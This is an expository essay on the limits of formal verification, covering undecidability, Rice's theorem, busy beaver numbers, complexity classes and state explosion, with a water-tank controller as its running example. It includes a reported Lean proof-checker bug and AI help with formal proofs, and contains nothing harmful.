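# Can real-world systems be proved correct in general? Undecidability, computational hardness and the limits of models

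## What it means to prove a system correct, and four claims that are often confused

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system does what its designers require. The system can be a program, a circuit, a communication protocol, or a machine together with the software that controls it. The practice goes back to the 1960s, when computer scientists wrote proofs about short programs by hand. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) reported that organisations from hardware vendors to government agencies had come to depend on an automated form of verification.

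Sceptics doubt that the systems people most want to trust can be proved correct. They usually call the problem "undecidable", "NP-complete" or "intractable", and some add that a proof cannot be about a physical object at all. These objections rest on different results and need different replies. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary and is easier with a small example.

### A tank and its specification

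A water tank has a pump and a controller. The controller reads the water level once a second and runs the pump only if the reading is below 95 litres. The pump adds at most 2 litres a second, and nothing else adds water. The level must never reach 100 litres.

Tanks like this have been a standard example for thirty years because they combine a program that acts in separate steps with a water level that changes continuously. Computer scientists call a model that combines the two a hybrid system. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) uses a tank whose level rises by an inch a second with the pump on and falls by two inches a second with it off. The level has to stay between 1 and 12 inches, although every command to the pump takes two seconds to work. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) uses a tank whose controller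 chooses the flow once per time interval, much like the controller above, which decides once a second.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. The tank's specification is that the level must never reach 100 litres. The rest of the description concerns the controller, the pump and their surroundings. A model is this description written in mathematical form, so that one can prove theorems about it.

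A specification covers only what its author put into it. A controller that never ran the pump would meet this one but leave the tank dry. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, recounts a more serious case from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only if they could factor a large number. Ronald Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting messages of the attacker's choice. Rabin's theorem was still true, but his formal requirement had left that attack out.

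Verification means establishing that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. Testing means running the system and observing what it does. Running the tank for a day yields 86,400 readings, one per second. If the level stays under 100 litres in all of them, this shows only how the tank behaved that day, and the next day may bring a different pattern of filling and draining. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that testers can try only finitely many inputs for a finite time, so tests can reveal faults but cannot establish that there are none. A proof covers all the cases, but only in the model. A test exercises the actual pump and sensor, and engineers often combine the two methods.

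### Verifiers, and two ways of building a proof

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and reports whether the system meets the specification. It is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Either property alone is easy to achieve, as the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer points out in Communications of the ACM, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Rice's theorem rules out having both for general programs.

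If a tool must give up soundness or completeness, Meyer would normally keep soundness, because a false alarm does less damage than a missed error. But he warns that in practice programmers abandon a tool when too many false alarms hide its useful reports. He also notes that whether a mistake counts as a failure of soundness or of completeness depends on what the tool is for. Suppose an analyser wrongly marks a piece of code as unreachable. If the tool only advises on style, this is a false alarm, which is a failure of completeness. But a compiler that deletes unreachable code would remove something the program needs, which is a failure of soundness.

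A verifier can work by exploring every configuration the system can be in. Each configuration is called a state, and the set of all states is the state space. If the tank's level is rounded to whole litres from 0 to 100 and the pump is either on or off, there are 202 states. A model checker starts from the permitted initial states, follows every possible step, and looks for a path to a forbidden state. If it finds one, it prints the path as a counterexample. Clarke and colleagues report that counterexamples are so useful for debugging that some people use model checkers only to get them. They estimate that plain enumeration can handle about a million states; larger systems need abstraction or a compact way of representing many states together.

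The other way is theorem proving, in which one describes the system by axioms and rules of inference and derives the specification as a theorem, without enumerating the system's states. For a requirement like the tank's, the usual tool is an invariant, a condition that always holds because it holds at the start and every step preserves it. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) uses this method on a water tank, taking the safety condition that the level stays below overflow as the candidate invariant. The checks include whether the condition holds in the initial states and whether the flow of water can break it.

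Finding an invariant that works can take thought. In *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021), the tank has both an upper and a lower limit. A person supplies an extended invariant as an annotation, and Isabelle, a program for developing formal proofs, then completes most of the rest of the proof automatically.

Proofs written by people can contain mistakes. MIRI describes a digital signature scheme from 2007 whose designers gave a four-page proof that it was secure. Two years later, other cryptographers broke it easily, and the proof turned out to contain an error. The remedy is a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a given proof follows from the rules. It can be small because it does not have to find the proof. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes one in which the code a user has to trust, including the statement of the logic and of the safety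 requirement, is under 2,700 lines.

Even a small proof checker can have bugs. Lean is a programming language and proof system that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a project for proving code correct. On 25 July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), a computer security project, both Lean's core checker and an independent checker, Nanoda, accepted the proof. Three days later a researcher traced the false proof to a bug in Lean's core, and Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026) announced a fix the same day. According to those notes, Nanoda did not share the bug, but an attacker could write one proof that exploited both it and a separate bug in Nanoda. Openwall quotes de Moura as saying that "this is going to keep happening", because AI systems are good at finding such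 holes. A machine-checked proof is still far better evidence than a proof that nobody has checked, but relying on it also means trusting the checker.

### What the words for difficulty mean

"Undecidable" and "NP-complete" describe decision problems. A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, such as "is x a prime number?" for every x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* stresses that these infinite families have a complexity, while single questions do not. Whether one particular controller is correct is therefore neither undecidable nor NP-complete, however hard it may be to find out.

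Complexity theorists count an algorithm as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and they call the class of problems with such algorithms P. For an input of 60 symbols, an algorithm that takes the square of the length needs 3,600 steps, while one whose steps double with every symbol needs 2^60, which is more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. Theorists normally count the steps for the hardest input of each size (the worst case), so a problem can count as hard even if most of its inputs are easy.

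Theorists compare two problems using a reduction, a recipe that turns any question of one family into a question of another family with the same answer. For example, "is x composite?" becomes "does x have a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than x − 1?" A fast method for deciding whether a number has a divisor between given limits therefore provides a fast method for recognising composite numbers. The reverse does not necessarily hold. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a fast test for primes in 2004, but it did not provide a fast method of factoring. Theorists show that a new problem is hard by reducing a known hard problem to the new one, with a recipe that is quick to carry out.

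A problem is NP-complete if it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers one can check quickly. The textbook example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula true, where the formula is built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Checking a given choice is quick, but finding one that works may mean trying a large share of the 2^n combinations of n variables. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every formula.

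The counterpart of NP-complete is coNP-complete, which describes the hardest problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly. One example is deciding whether a formula is true for every choice of values, since a single failing choice shows that it isn't. Questions about correctness are often similar. One bad run shows that a system violates its specification, but a "yes" answer covers every run, and there may be no short proof of it.

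PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, though solving them may take an enormous amount of time. Even a small memory allows a very long computation. For example, a counter with 60 binary digits fits in eight bytes and passes through 2^60 values before it repeats. A typical PSPACE-complete problem is to decide whether the first player can always win a game in which two players take turns fixing the variables of a formula, the first trying to make it true and the second to make it false. No single choice of values settles this, because a winning strategy must include a reply to every move the opponent might make.

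A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly on every input in finite time, even with unlimited memory. An undecidable problem can still be partly solvable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* gives the example of logically valid formulas, which are true under every interpretation of their symbols. A program can list all the valid formulas, so any valid formula will eventually appear. If a formula is not valid, the search may go on forever without establishing that.

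### Four claims

People who call correctness "intractable" can mean any of the following:

1. No algorithm can verify every program.
2. Verifying finite systems takes too long.
3. Nobody can automate the finding of proofs, even if machines can check them.
4. A physical system is not the kind of thing a proof is about.

It is easy to move from one of these claims to another without noticing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, begins with the size of neural networks. Even a small one has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hechanges the subject soon after to whether anyone can describe the real world accurately enough for a proof to matter. Both points may be right, but solving either problem would not solve the other. A tool that could handle billions of parameters,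 for example, would still need an accurate description of the world.

The claim that no algorithm can verify every program requires an impossibility theorem. Computability theory provides one, which follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. The theorem is not in dispute, but people disagree about how much follows from it. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, discusses a paper that applied such a result to AI. The response says that if the result made the foundational problems of formal verification intractable, there would be a case for withdrawing resources from the whole field, but it argues that the result has no such consequence.

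The claim that finite systems take too long to verify must rest on complexity theory, not undecidability, because a finite state space can in principle be searched completely. The claim also needs two premises. The first is mathematical. In their lecture, Clarke and colleagues say that enormous state spaces are unavoidable in the worst case if P and PSPACE are different classes, which nearly everyone believes but nobody has proved. The second premise is empirical, that the systems engineers build resemble the worst case. Clarke and colleagues also report steady progress on the special types of system that occur often in practice, which is at least a reason not to assume this resemblance.

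The claim that nobody can automate the finding of proofs used to rest on experience. Clarke and colleagues recall that hand-made proofs demanded ingenuity and did not scale to large programs, and in 2005 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of MIRI, still assumed that people would choose the intermediate steps in proofs about processor designs. That experience is now out of date. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI, without special training in theorem proving, that translated the compression library zlib into Lean and then proved the translation correct for every possible input. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that by September 2026 OpenAI was also delivering new mathematical results in Lean. One could still argue from complexity theory that no method finds proofs quickly in every case, but *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, a survey of these results for programmers,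 stresses that the bounds apply to people as much as to computers, so they are not limits on automation in particular.

No theorem could establish that proofs are not about physical systems, because that claim concerns the relation between theorems and physical things. It needs a philosophical argument, together with facts about how well particular models fit. The philosopher James Fetzer made the argument in 1988. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, deduction can show that a program agrees with its specification, but the machine running the program can still malfunction, and only observation can provide evidence of whether it does. In his part of the Turing Award lecture, Sifakis says that a model must be faithful, meaning that any property verified for the model also holds for the real system. In 2009 he thought that engineers could build such models for hardware or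 software separately, but not at the same level of detail for the two together.

Behind these disagreements are three demands that people tend to make together: full automation, which means that a machine finds the proof without help; generality, which means that one method works for every system of some broad kind; and a guarantee that holds in the real world and not only in a model. A project can give up one of these and keep the others. A team that guides a proof about a single chip design by hand has given up automation and generality, and undecidability does not prevent such a proof. A fully automatic checker for a narrow class of programs has given up only generality. A proof about a model may be automatic and general and still leave open whether the model matches the real system. The owner of the tank needs the actual tank not to overflow, but does not need a verifier for all programs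 or care whether a person or a machine found the proof.

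## The case that no general verifier can exist

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable. Most other impossibility results about verification follow from this by short arguments.

### The halting theorem

A program is text and takes text as input, so one program can take another as input, as compilers do. A program can even take its own text as input.

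Suppose someone has written a program H that takes any program M and any input x, always finishes, and answers "yes" if M eventually halts on x and "no" if M runs forever. With H as a component, one can write another program, G, which takes a text y and does the following:

1. G asks H whether the program y halts when its input is y itself.
2. If H answers "no", G halts.
3. If H answers "yes", G enters an endless loop.

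When G runs on its own text, it first calls H to check whether G halts on that input. If H returns "yes", G loops forever, and if H returns "no", G halts, so H is wrong either way. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

One can patch H to give the right answer about this particular G. But the patched H is a different program, and the same construction produces a new G on which it fails.

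### From halting to safety, and Rice's theorem

Any question about whether a program halts can be turned into a question about safety, even though a pump controller that never halts can be safe. Given a program P and an input x, one can write a controller for the water tank that keeps the pump off while it simulates P on x. The simulated program has no access to the pump. If the simulation finishes, the controller switches the pump on and leaves it on until the tank overflows.

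This controller violates the tank's specification exactly when P halts on x. A verifier that could determine whether any given controller was safe would therefore also solve the halting problem. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the more general result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever reaches a given state from given starting states.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that covers a much wider range of properties. It has two conditions:

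- The property depends only on what the program computes, meaning which inputs it halts on and what it outputs for them. If two programs compute the same thing, then either both have the property or neither does, however different their texts are.
- The property is non-trivial, which means that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

If a property meets both conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

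The proof is another reduction from halting. Suppose that a program that never halts on any input lacks the property. (If it has the property, run the argument on the opposite property.) By the second condition, some program A has the property. Given P and x, write a program Q that runs P on x, throws away the result, and then runs A on Q's input. If P halts on x, Q computes what A computes, so it has the property. If P doesn't halt on x, Q never halts on any input, so it lacks the property. Anyone who could decide the property could therefore decide whether P halts on x.

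A text editor can check whether a program has at most 1,000 lines. This property fails the first condition, because a long program and a short one can compute the same thing. "The program halts within 50 steps" also fails the first condition, because a fast program and a slow one can give the same answers. But "whenever the program gives an output, the output is at most 50" meets both conditions, so no algorithm decides it for all programs.

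The first condition also means that Rice's theorem does not automatically cover safety. Whether a controller ever runs the pump at the wrong moment may depend on intermediate steps that do not affect its final output. The tank argument does cover safety, because it reduces halting to safety directly.

### Degrees of undecidability

Some undecidable problems are harder than others. If a program does something forbidden, running it can reveal this. When the program has infinitely many inputs, a tester can interleave the runs, taking one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. This procedure eventually detects every unsafe program.

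There is no corresponding way to confirm safety. Suppose some procedure eventually confirmed every safe program and never confirmed an unsafe one, though it might run forever on unsafe ones. If we ran it alongside the search for violations, one of the two would eventually finish. This would decide whether the program was safe, which no algorithm can do in general. So any procedure that confirms only safe programs must leave some safe programs unconfirmed, even with unlimited time.

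It is harder still to establish that a program halts on every input with the right answer. Even halting on every input is difficult to check. Watching a program run cannot reveal a failure to halt, because a run that has not finished may still finish. No other procedure can recognise every such failure either. If one could, we could apply it to a program that ignores its input and runs another program, P. This program fails to halt exactly when P never halts, so running the procedure alongside P would decide the halting problem.

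Recognising programs that halt on every input is no easier, because no procedure can list all of them and nothing else. Suppose one could. Then one could write a program D that takes a number n, runs the nth program on the list with input n, and gives a different output from that program's. D halts on every input, so it must be on the list, say in place k. But then D, given k, would have to give an output different from its own, which is impossible.

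Logicians rank problems by asking what one could solve with an imaginary device that could always tell whether a program halts on a given input. Such a device could determine whether a program is safe, because one could ask it whether a search for safety violations ever ends. It could not always determine whether a program halts on every input.

Engineers can often avoid the harder problem by setting a deadline. A controller that must "eventually" react to a high reading can delay indefinitely without ever clearly violating its specification. Requiring a reaction within one second turns the requirement into an ordinary safety property, because any violation can be detected once that second has passed.

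### What verifiers have to give up

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, worked out what Rice's theorem implies for verifiers that must always finish. Their verifier takes a program and an assertion about what it computes, drawn from a fixed set, and returns "true" or "don't know". They also require that the verifier can prove at least one assertion about each program, and that whenever it can prove an assertion, it can prove every weaker one in the set.

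They showed that such a verifier can be both sound and complete only if every assertion in the set is trivial, meaning that it holds of every program or of none. A sound and complete verifier returns "don't know" only when the assertion is false, so it decides every assertion in the set. By Rice's theorem, this is possible only for trivial assertions.

Programmers encounter the resulting incompleteness whenever a compiler checks types. A typical compiler rejects a program if a function declared to return a number contains a line that returns text, even if that line can never run.

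Another of their results gives more reason for optimism. Unless the assertions are trivial, there is no best sound verifier. If a sound verifier answers "don't know" about some program Q and an assertion that is true of Q, we can add one line that makes it answer "true" for exactly this pair. The new verifier is still sound and proves more than the old one.

Every sound verifier misses some correct programs. One can repair any particular omission by adding a line that accepts the missed program Q, so undecidability does not define a fixed set of programs that no verifier can handle. The repaired verifier will still miss others, however, and someone has to know that the assertion is true of Q before adding the line, which the construction doesn't help with.

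Cousot and colleagues also compared verifiers with analysers. An analyser receives only a program and has to come up with an assertion about it, much as a tool might have to find an invariant for the tank when nobody has supplied one. Any analyser can do a verifier's job, by checking whether the assertion it found implies the one in question. If the set of assertions is finite, one can usually go the other way as well, by trying the assertions one after another and keeping the strongest that the verifier proves. (This requires a verifier that can also prove "both a and b" whenever it proves each of them and the set contains the combination.)

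No general method turns verifiers into analysers when there are infinitely many assertions. Cousot and colleagues take the assertions "halts on input 0 within n steps", one for every n, together with an assertion that is true of all programs. A verifier can check any of the step assertions by running the program for n steps. An analyser of the same power would have to return the exact number of steps, or the always-true assertion if the program never halts, which would solve the halting problem. Cousot and colleagues state the theorem for every infinite set of assertions, which is too strong, because an infinite set of assertions that are all true of every program causes no difficulty. But their example is enough to show that finding a true assertion can be impossible in general even where checking one is easy.

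### Proofs of unpredictable length

A time limit does not get round the halting theorem. If a program is still running at the limit, we can conclude that it will never stop only if the limit was long enough, and no general method can calculate how long that is for every program.

The standard way to study this is with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A machine's program is a table with a finite number of control states, and that number measures the program's size. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the mathematician Tibor Radó invented what he called the busy beaver game in 1962. The aim is to find the machine of a given size that runs longest before halting. The number of steps it takes is the busy beaver number, BB(n), where n is the number of states.

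BB(n) exists for every n, because there are only finitely many machines of each size, but no algorithm computes it. If one did, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts by computing BB(n) and running the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt. The same argument shows that no computable function is always at least as large as BB(n), so no formula can give a time limit long enough for every machine that halts.

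Busy beaver numbers grow very quickly. BB(5) is 47,176,870. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly account of busy beaver research, volunteers finished translating the proof of this value into Lean in July 2026, after one of them used the AI model Claude to translate nearly all of it. Nobody knows BB(6). In 2016 the best lower bound quoted in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* was a number with 36,535 digits, and the present one is far too large to describe by its number of digits. It is defined by three towers of tens, in which each ten is the exponent of the one below. The first tower has eight tens, and the height of each later tower is the value of the one before. BB(6) is larger than the value of the third tower. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* adds that finding the exact value requires solving a problem that resembles the Collatz conjecture, because one of the six-state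 machines, named Antihydra, encodes such a problem.

*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* applies the same reasoning to proofs. Every machine that halts has at least one proof that it does, the record of its run. For each machine of size n that halts, take the shortest such proof, and let g(n) be the length of the longest of these. If we could compute g(n), or any upper limit for it, we could decide whether a machine halts by checking the finitely many proofs up to that length. If none of them worked, the machine would never halt. Since no algorithm can decide this for every machine, no computable function of a machine's size limits the length of the proof needed to show that it halts.

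But g(n) concerns the worst program of each size, and some programs are easy to verify. For example, one line is enough to prove that a loop counting down from 100 to 0 terminates.

### Programs that set theory cannot settle

In a given system of axioms, some programs that never halt cannot be proved never to halt. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a short argument. Take a system T in which one can prove only true statements. Let M be a machine that searches all the proofs in T for one showing that M itself never stops, and stops if it finds one. (There are standard ways to give a program access to its own text.) If M stopped, T would contain a proof of a false statement. So M never stops, and T contains no proof of this.

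The best-known examples concern ZFC, the axioms of set theory on which mathematicians usually base the rest of mathematics. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZFC is consistent, one cannot prove its consistency from its own axioms. One can write a program for a machine that lists the theorems of ZFC and stops if it reaches a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but no proof in ZFC can establish that it does.

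Such machines can be surprisingly small. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* traces the record for the smallest back to May 2016, when Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson produced one with 7,910 states. Their machine depends on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. Stefan O'Rear soon replaced it with machines that search for contradictions directly, first with 1,919 states and then with 748. The 1,919-state machine is comparable to a Python program of 100 to 200 lines, according to *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*. Andrew Wade reached 432 states in August 2025. The record then fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, with ChatGPT and Claude helping to find some of the machines and formalise the proofs. The current record is Vladimir Reshetnikov's machine, which has 215 states.

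Part of the saving comes from choosing simpler axioms. Ligocki and House, who work on busy beaver problems, explain that O'Rear's and Wade's machines leave out two of ZFC's axioms, regularity and choice. Logicians can convert any proof of a contradiction in ZFC into one in the smaller theory, so either both theories are consistent or neither is. The 230-state machine that held the record for two days uses a theory that seems to have just one axiom schema (a template for infinitely many axioms), according to Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026).

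Ligocki also warned that the machines down to 432 states might contain small bugs, since as far as he knew nobody had formally verified them. The three most recent record machines, with 254, 230 and 215 states, come with proofs in Rocq, a proof system comparable to Lean.

Mathematicians have proved the value of BB(5), so the smallest n for which set theory cannot settle BB(n) is at least 6. It is at most 215, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

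What one can prove depends on the axioms one accepts, so *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* goes too far in concluding that mathematics is not powerful enough ever to prove how such programs behave. Anyone who accepts "ZFC is consistent" as a further axiom can prove that the 215-state machine never halts. The extended system will in turn be unable to prove that some other machine never halts, so no list of axioms that a computer can generate is enough to prove how every program behaves. But people built these machines specifically to encode the consistency of set theory, and someone designing a pump controller has no reason to do the same.

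### Real computers have finite memory

All of these results concern machines with unlimited memory. In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that infinite memory was essential to his theoretical arguments, and he described the ACE, an early computer, as a practical version of the same type of machine.

Many people who hear about the halting theorem object that no real computer has unlimited memory. The objection came up in 2009 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. One participant had argued that if computers with infinite memory have limits, computers with finite memory must have them too. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, replied that, according to a theorem from a computer science paper, every computation that never halts on a computer with finite memory can in principle be detected.

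The method is to count the configurations the computer can be in, including the contents of its memory, then run the program and record each configuration it reaches. If there are N configurations, then within N steps the program must halt or return to an earlier one. A deterministic machine always does the same thing from the same configuration, so once it repeats one, it will loop forever. A computer with three bits of memory and nothing else has eight configurations, so eight steps are always enough to tell whether a program halts.

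Powell's reply is correct, and it removes the impossibility for any computer with fixed memory. Safety also becomes decidable, because one can check whether a forbidden configuration occurs before the first repetition. If the program receives inputs as it runs, one must follow every possible input from every configuration, as a model checker does. On a computer with fixed memory, even the 215-state machine would have to halt, repeat a configuration or run out of space, and the record of its run would prove which of these happened.

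The remaining problem is the size of N. Powell quoted the paper's warning that N is usually so huge that the result is "only theoretical", but disagreed. He thought programmers could split a program into functions that each needed only a few mebibytes of memory, and that each function would then have "terabytes or less of possible states", which would fit on a disk.

This estimate is mistaken because Powell took the number of possible memory contents to be the square of the number of bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible contents, so one mebibyte, or 8,388,608 bits, has 2^8,388,608 of them, a number with more than 2.5 million digits. The square of 8,388,608 is about 70 trillion, which is roughly the scale Powell had in mind.

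Many programs can be checked much faster than by listing their configurations, but no method is much faster for all programs. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* shows this with a finite version of Turing's argument. If a predictor could tell whether any program halts within n steps, always in clearly fewer than n steps, one could again write a program G that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, with enough time left to halt before the limit. Apart from some overhead for simulating one program inside another, the fastest general way to find out whether a program halts within n steps is therefore to run it for n steps.

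## The case that finite systems are still too hard to verify

The remaining objection to verifying a computer with fixed memory is that it would take too long. People usually express this as "verifying correctness is NP-complete". That is true of finding failures in short runs, but it understates the difficulty of verifying most finite systems and is false of verification in general.

### Finding a bug is a satisfiability problem

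For any formula F built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", we can write a program that reads a value for each variable, evaluates F, and fails if F is true. If the specification is that the program never fails, the program meets it exactly when no choice of values makes F true.

For example, let F be "(x or y) and (not x or y) and not y". The last part forces y to be false, the first part then forces x to be true, and this makes the middle part false. No values satisfy F, so the program is correct. If we delete "and not y", the program fails whenever y is true.

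The program is barely longer than the formula, so a fast verifier for such programs would also give a fast way to solve satisfiability, and therefore every other problem in NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. It is easy, however, to write a program that takes 300 different names and fails if they are all friends. A verifier that could quickly tell whether this program ever fails could therefore quickly tell whether such a group exists.

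A program can also be translated into a formula if each line runs at most once. Every intermediate result gets its own variable and conditions that force it to have the right value. If a line computes z as "x or y", three conditions are enough: "not x, or z", "not y, or z" and "x, or y, or not z". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, called the Tseitin encoding, in its work on the difficulty of satisfiability. With the added condition "the program fails", some choice of values satisfies the whole formula exactly when some input makes the program fail.

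Loops cause no difficulty if the question covers only a fixed number of steps. To ask whether the water tank can overflow within a minute, one writes 60 copies of the conditions that describe one second and uses the final water level in each copy as the starting level in the next.

Deciding whether a program of this kind can fail is therefore NP-complete. Running the program on a failing input quickly confirms a "yes" answer. Deciding whether the program never fails is the opposite question, which is coNP-complete. An algorithm that decides one also decides the other, with "yes" and "no" exchanged. The two questions differ only in how easily one can give evidence for a "yes" answer.

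A case of the travelling salesman problem shows how large this difference can be. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden on 18 March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could check the length by adding up the distances. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. They closed the remaining gap of 69 units in May 2004, confirming that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. A reported bug can be checked directly, like the length of Helsgaun's tour, but proving a system correct means ruling out every possible bug, as the researchers had to rule out every shorter tour.

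### Where the label "NP-complete" fits

The general verification problem is NP-hard, which means that every problem in NP reduces to it. For instance, a program can try all the values of a formula's variables, stop if it finds a satisfying choice, and otherwise loop forever. This program halts exactly when the formula is satisfiable. But the general verification problem is not NP-complete, because an NP-complete problem must belong to NP. A computer can solve any problem in NP, however slowly, by trying every possible piece of evidence for a "yes", while no algorithm solves the general verification problem.

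Several problems lie between short runs and unlimited memory:

| What one verifies | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| A system given as a full list of its states and steps | Time proportional to the number of states |
| A program in which each line runs at most once, or a fixed number of steps of any program | Finding a failure is NP-complete, proving correctness is coNP-complete |
| A finite-state system given as a program, with no limit on steps | PSPACE-complete |
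| The same, with functions that can call themselves to any depth | EXPTIME-complete |
| A program with unlimited memory | Undecidable |

Verifying a finite system is easy given a full list of its states, but programmers don't write systems that way. They describe a system with a huge number of states in a few lines, and complexity theorists measure the difficulty of verification against the length of that description.

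Removing the limit on steps makes the problem harder because a failure can occur very late in a run. Suppose the tank's controller contains a 60-bit counter that goes up by one every second, and a bug switches the pump on permanently when the counter reaches its maximum. The shortest run that reveals the bug has about 2^60 steps, so nobody can check that run quickly.

A computer can still search for such a run with little memory. To find out whether the system can get from state s to state t in at most 2^60 steps, it tries every state m as a halfway point and checks whether the system can get from s to m and from m to t in at most 2^59 steps each. It splits each of these checks in the same way. It has to store only one halfway point for each of the 60 levels, but it repeats an enormous amount of work.

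Function calls can have a similar effect even without loops. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, by Ron Pressler, gives an example program with no loops and only true-or-false variables. The first function calls the second twice, once with a set to true and once with a set to false, and returns true only if both calls do. The second calls the third in the same way for b, but returns true if either call does. The functions alternate like this through six variables, and the last evaluates "((a and b) or c) and not d and (e or f)". This amounts to the game used earlier as the typical PSPACE-complete problem, in which one player chooses a, c and e to make the formula false, and the other chooses b, d and f to make it true. Here the first player wins by setting a and c to false. With six variables, the program evaluates the formula 64 times. With 60, it would do so 2^60 times, although the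 program would be only about ten times as long.

If functions can also call themselves to any depth, the stack of unfinished calls can grow without limit. Verification is still decidable when the variables have finitely many values, but it is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in time exponential in some power of the input's length. It becomes undecidable when two such programs can exchange messages, because together they can simulate any Turing machine. One program's stack stores the tape to the left of the current position, and the other's stores the tape to the right.

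### State explosion

Combining systems multiplies their numbers of states, an effect computer scientists call state explosion. The tank, with its level rounded to whole litres, had 202 states. Three tanks have about 8.2 million states, and ten have about 10^23. A checker that examined a billion states a second would need about 3.6 million years to check all the states of ten tanks.

The number of possible inputs to a circuit grows in the same way. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input pairs, and checking all of them at a billion a second would take about 585 years. For 64-bit numbers there are 2^128 pairs, and the check would take about 10^22 years, nearly 800 billion times the age of the universe.

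Checking every case is the crudest method. If the ten tanks are independent, verifying one is enough. The difficulty arises when they interact, for example by drawing on the same water supply. Even then, a system of a few large components would be manageable if the work of verification grew steeply with the number of components but only modestly with their size.

Pressler describes a 2005 paper in which Stéphane Demri, François Laroussinie and Philippe Schnoebelen concluded that this hope probably fails in general. This is because k small components can together simulate a machine that has about k cells of memory and may choose between several next steps. Pressler summarizes the result as "correctness doesn't decompose". The result is about arbitrary components, so engineers can still choose components that interact in simple ways.

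Pressler also gives an example with just two functions. One tests whether a number is prime. The other takes an even number, tries every way of splitting it into two parts, and crashes if it never finds two primes. Whether it can crash depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. (His prime test wrongly accepts 1, so the program actually checks a slightly weaker conjecture.) When Pressler wrote in 2016, nobody had proved Goldbach's conjecture in more than 270 years. For 32-bit integers, though, computers had already checked every case, so the answer was known.

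### Could better tools make correctness cheap?

Pressler wrote his essay against the claim that software is easy to get right with the proper tools. His argument starts from bounded halting, the finite version of Turing's argument. No method that takes far fewer than n steps can tell, for every program, whether it stops within n steps. This rests on what is now called the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The theorem shows that computers given more time can solve some problems that they cannot solve with less.

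The number n can be far larger than the length of the question. Written as an ordinary numeral, 2^60 has only 19 digits, so a method that needs about n steps takes time exponential in the length of the question. This is a theorem, proved without assuming that P differs from NP. It also means that EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no fast algorithm, which nobody has shown for NP-complete problems.

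Pressler concludes that no programming language can make verification easy in general. If some language made every correct program easy to verify, one could translate a Python program into that language and verify it there, so Python programs would already be easy to verify. Some languages require every loop to count down, which guarantees that programs halt. This doesn't make them easy to verify, because one can add a counter that starts at 2^100 to every loop of any program without changing how it behaves in practice.

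This is a good argument against a tool that is supposed to work quickly on every program. But Pressler also claims that verification takes at least as many steps in the worst case as the system has states, even for machines with little memory. Nobody has proved this for systems described compactly. The argument needs a program that runs the halting predictor inside itself. A program with 60 bits of memory can run for up to 2^60 steps, but the predictor may need far more than 60 bits, in which case it won't fit inside the program. For compact finite-state systems, even the weaker claim that no fast verifier exists depends on the conjecture that P and PSPACE are different.

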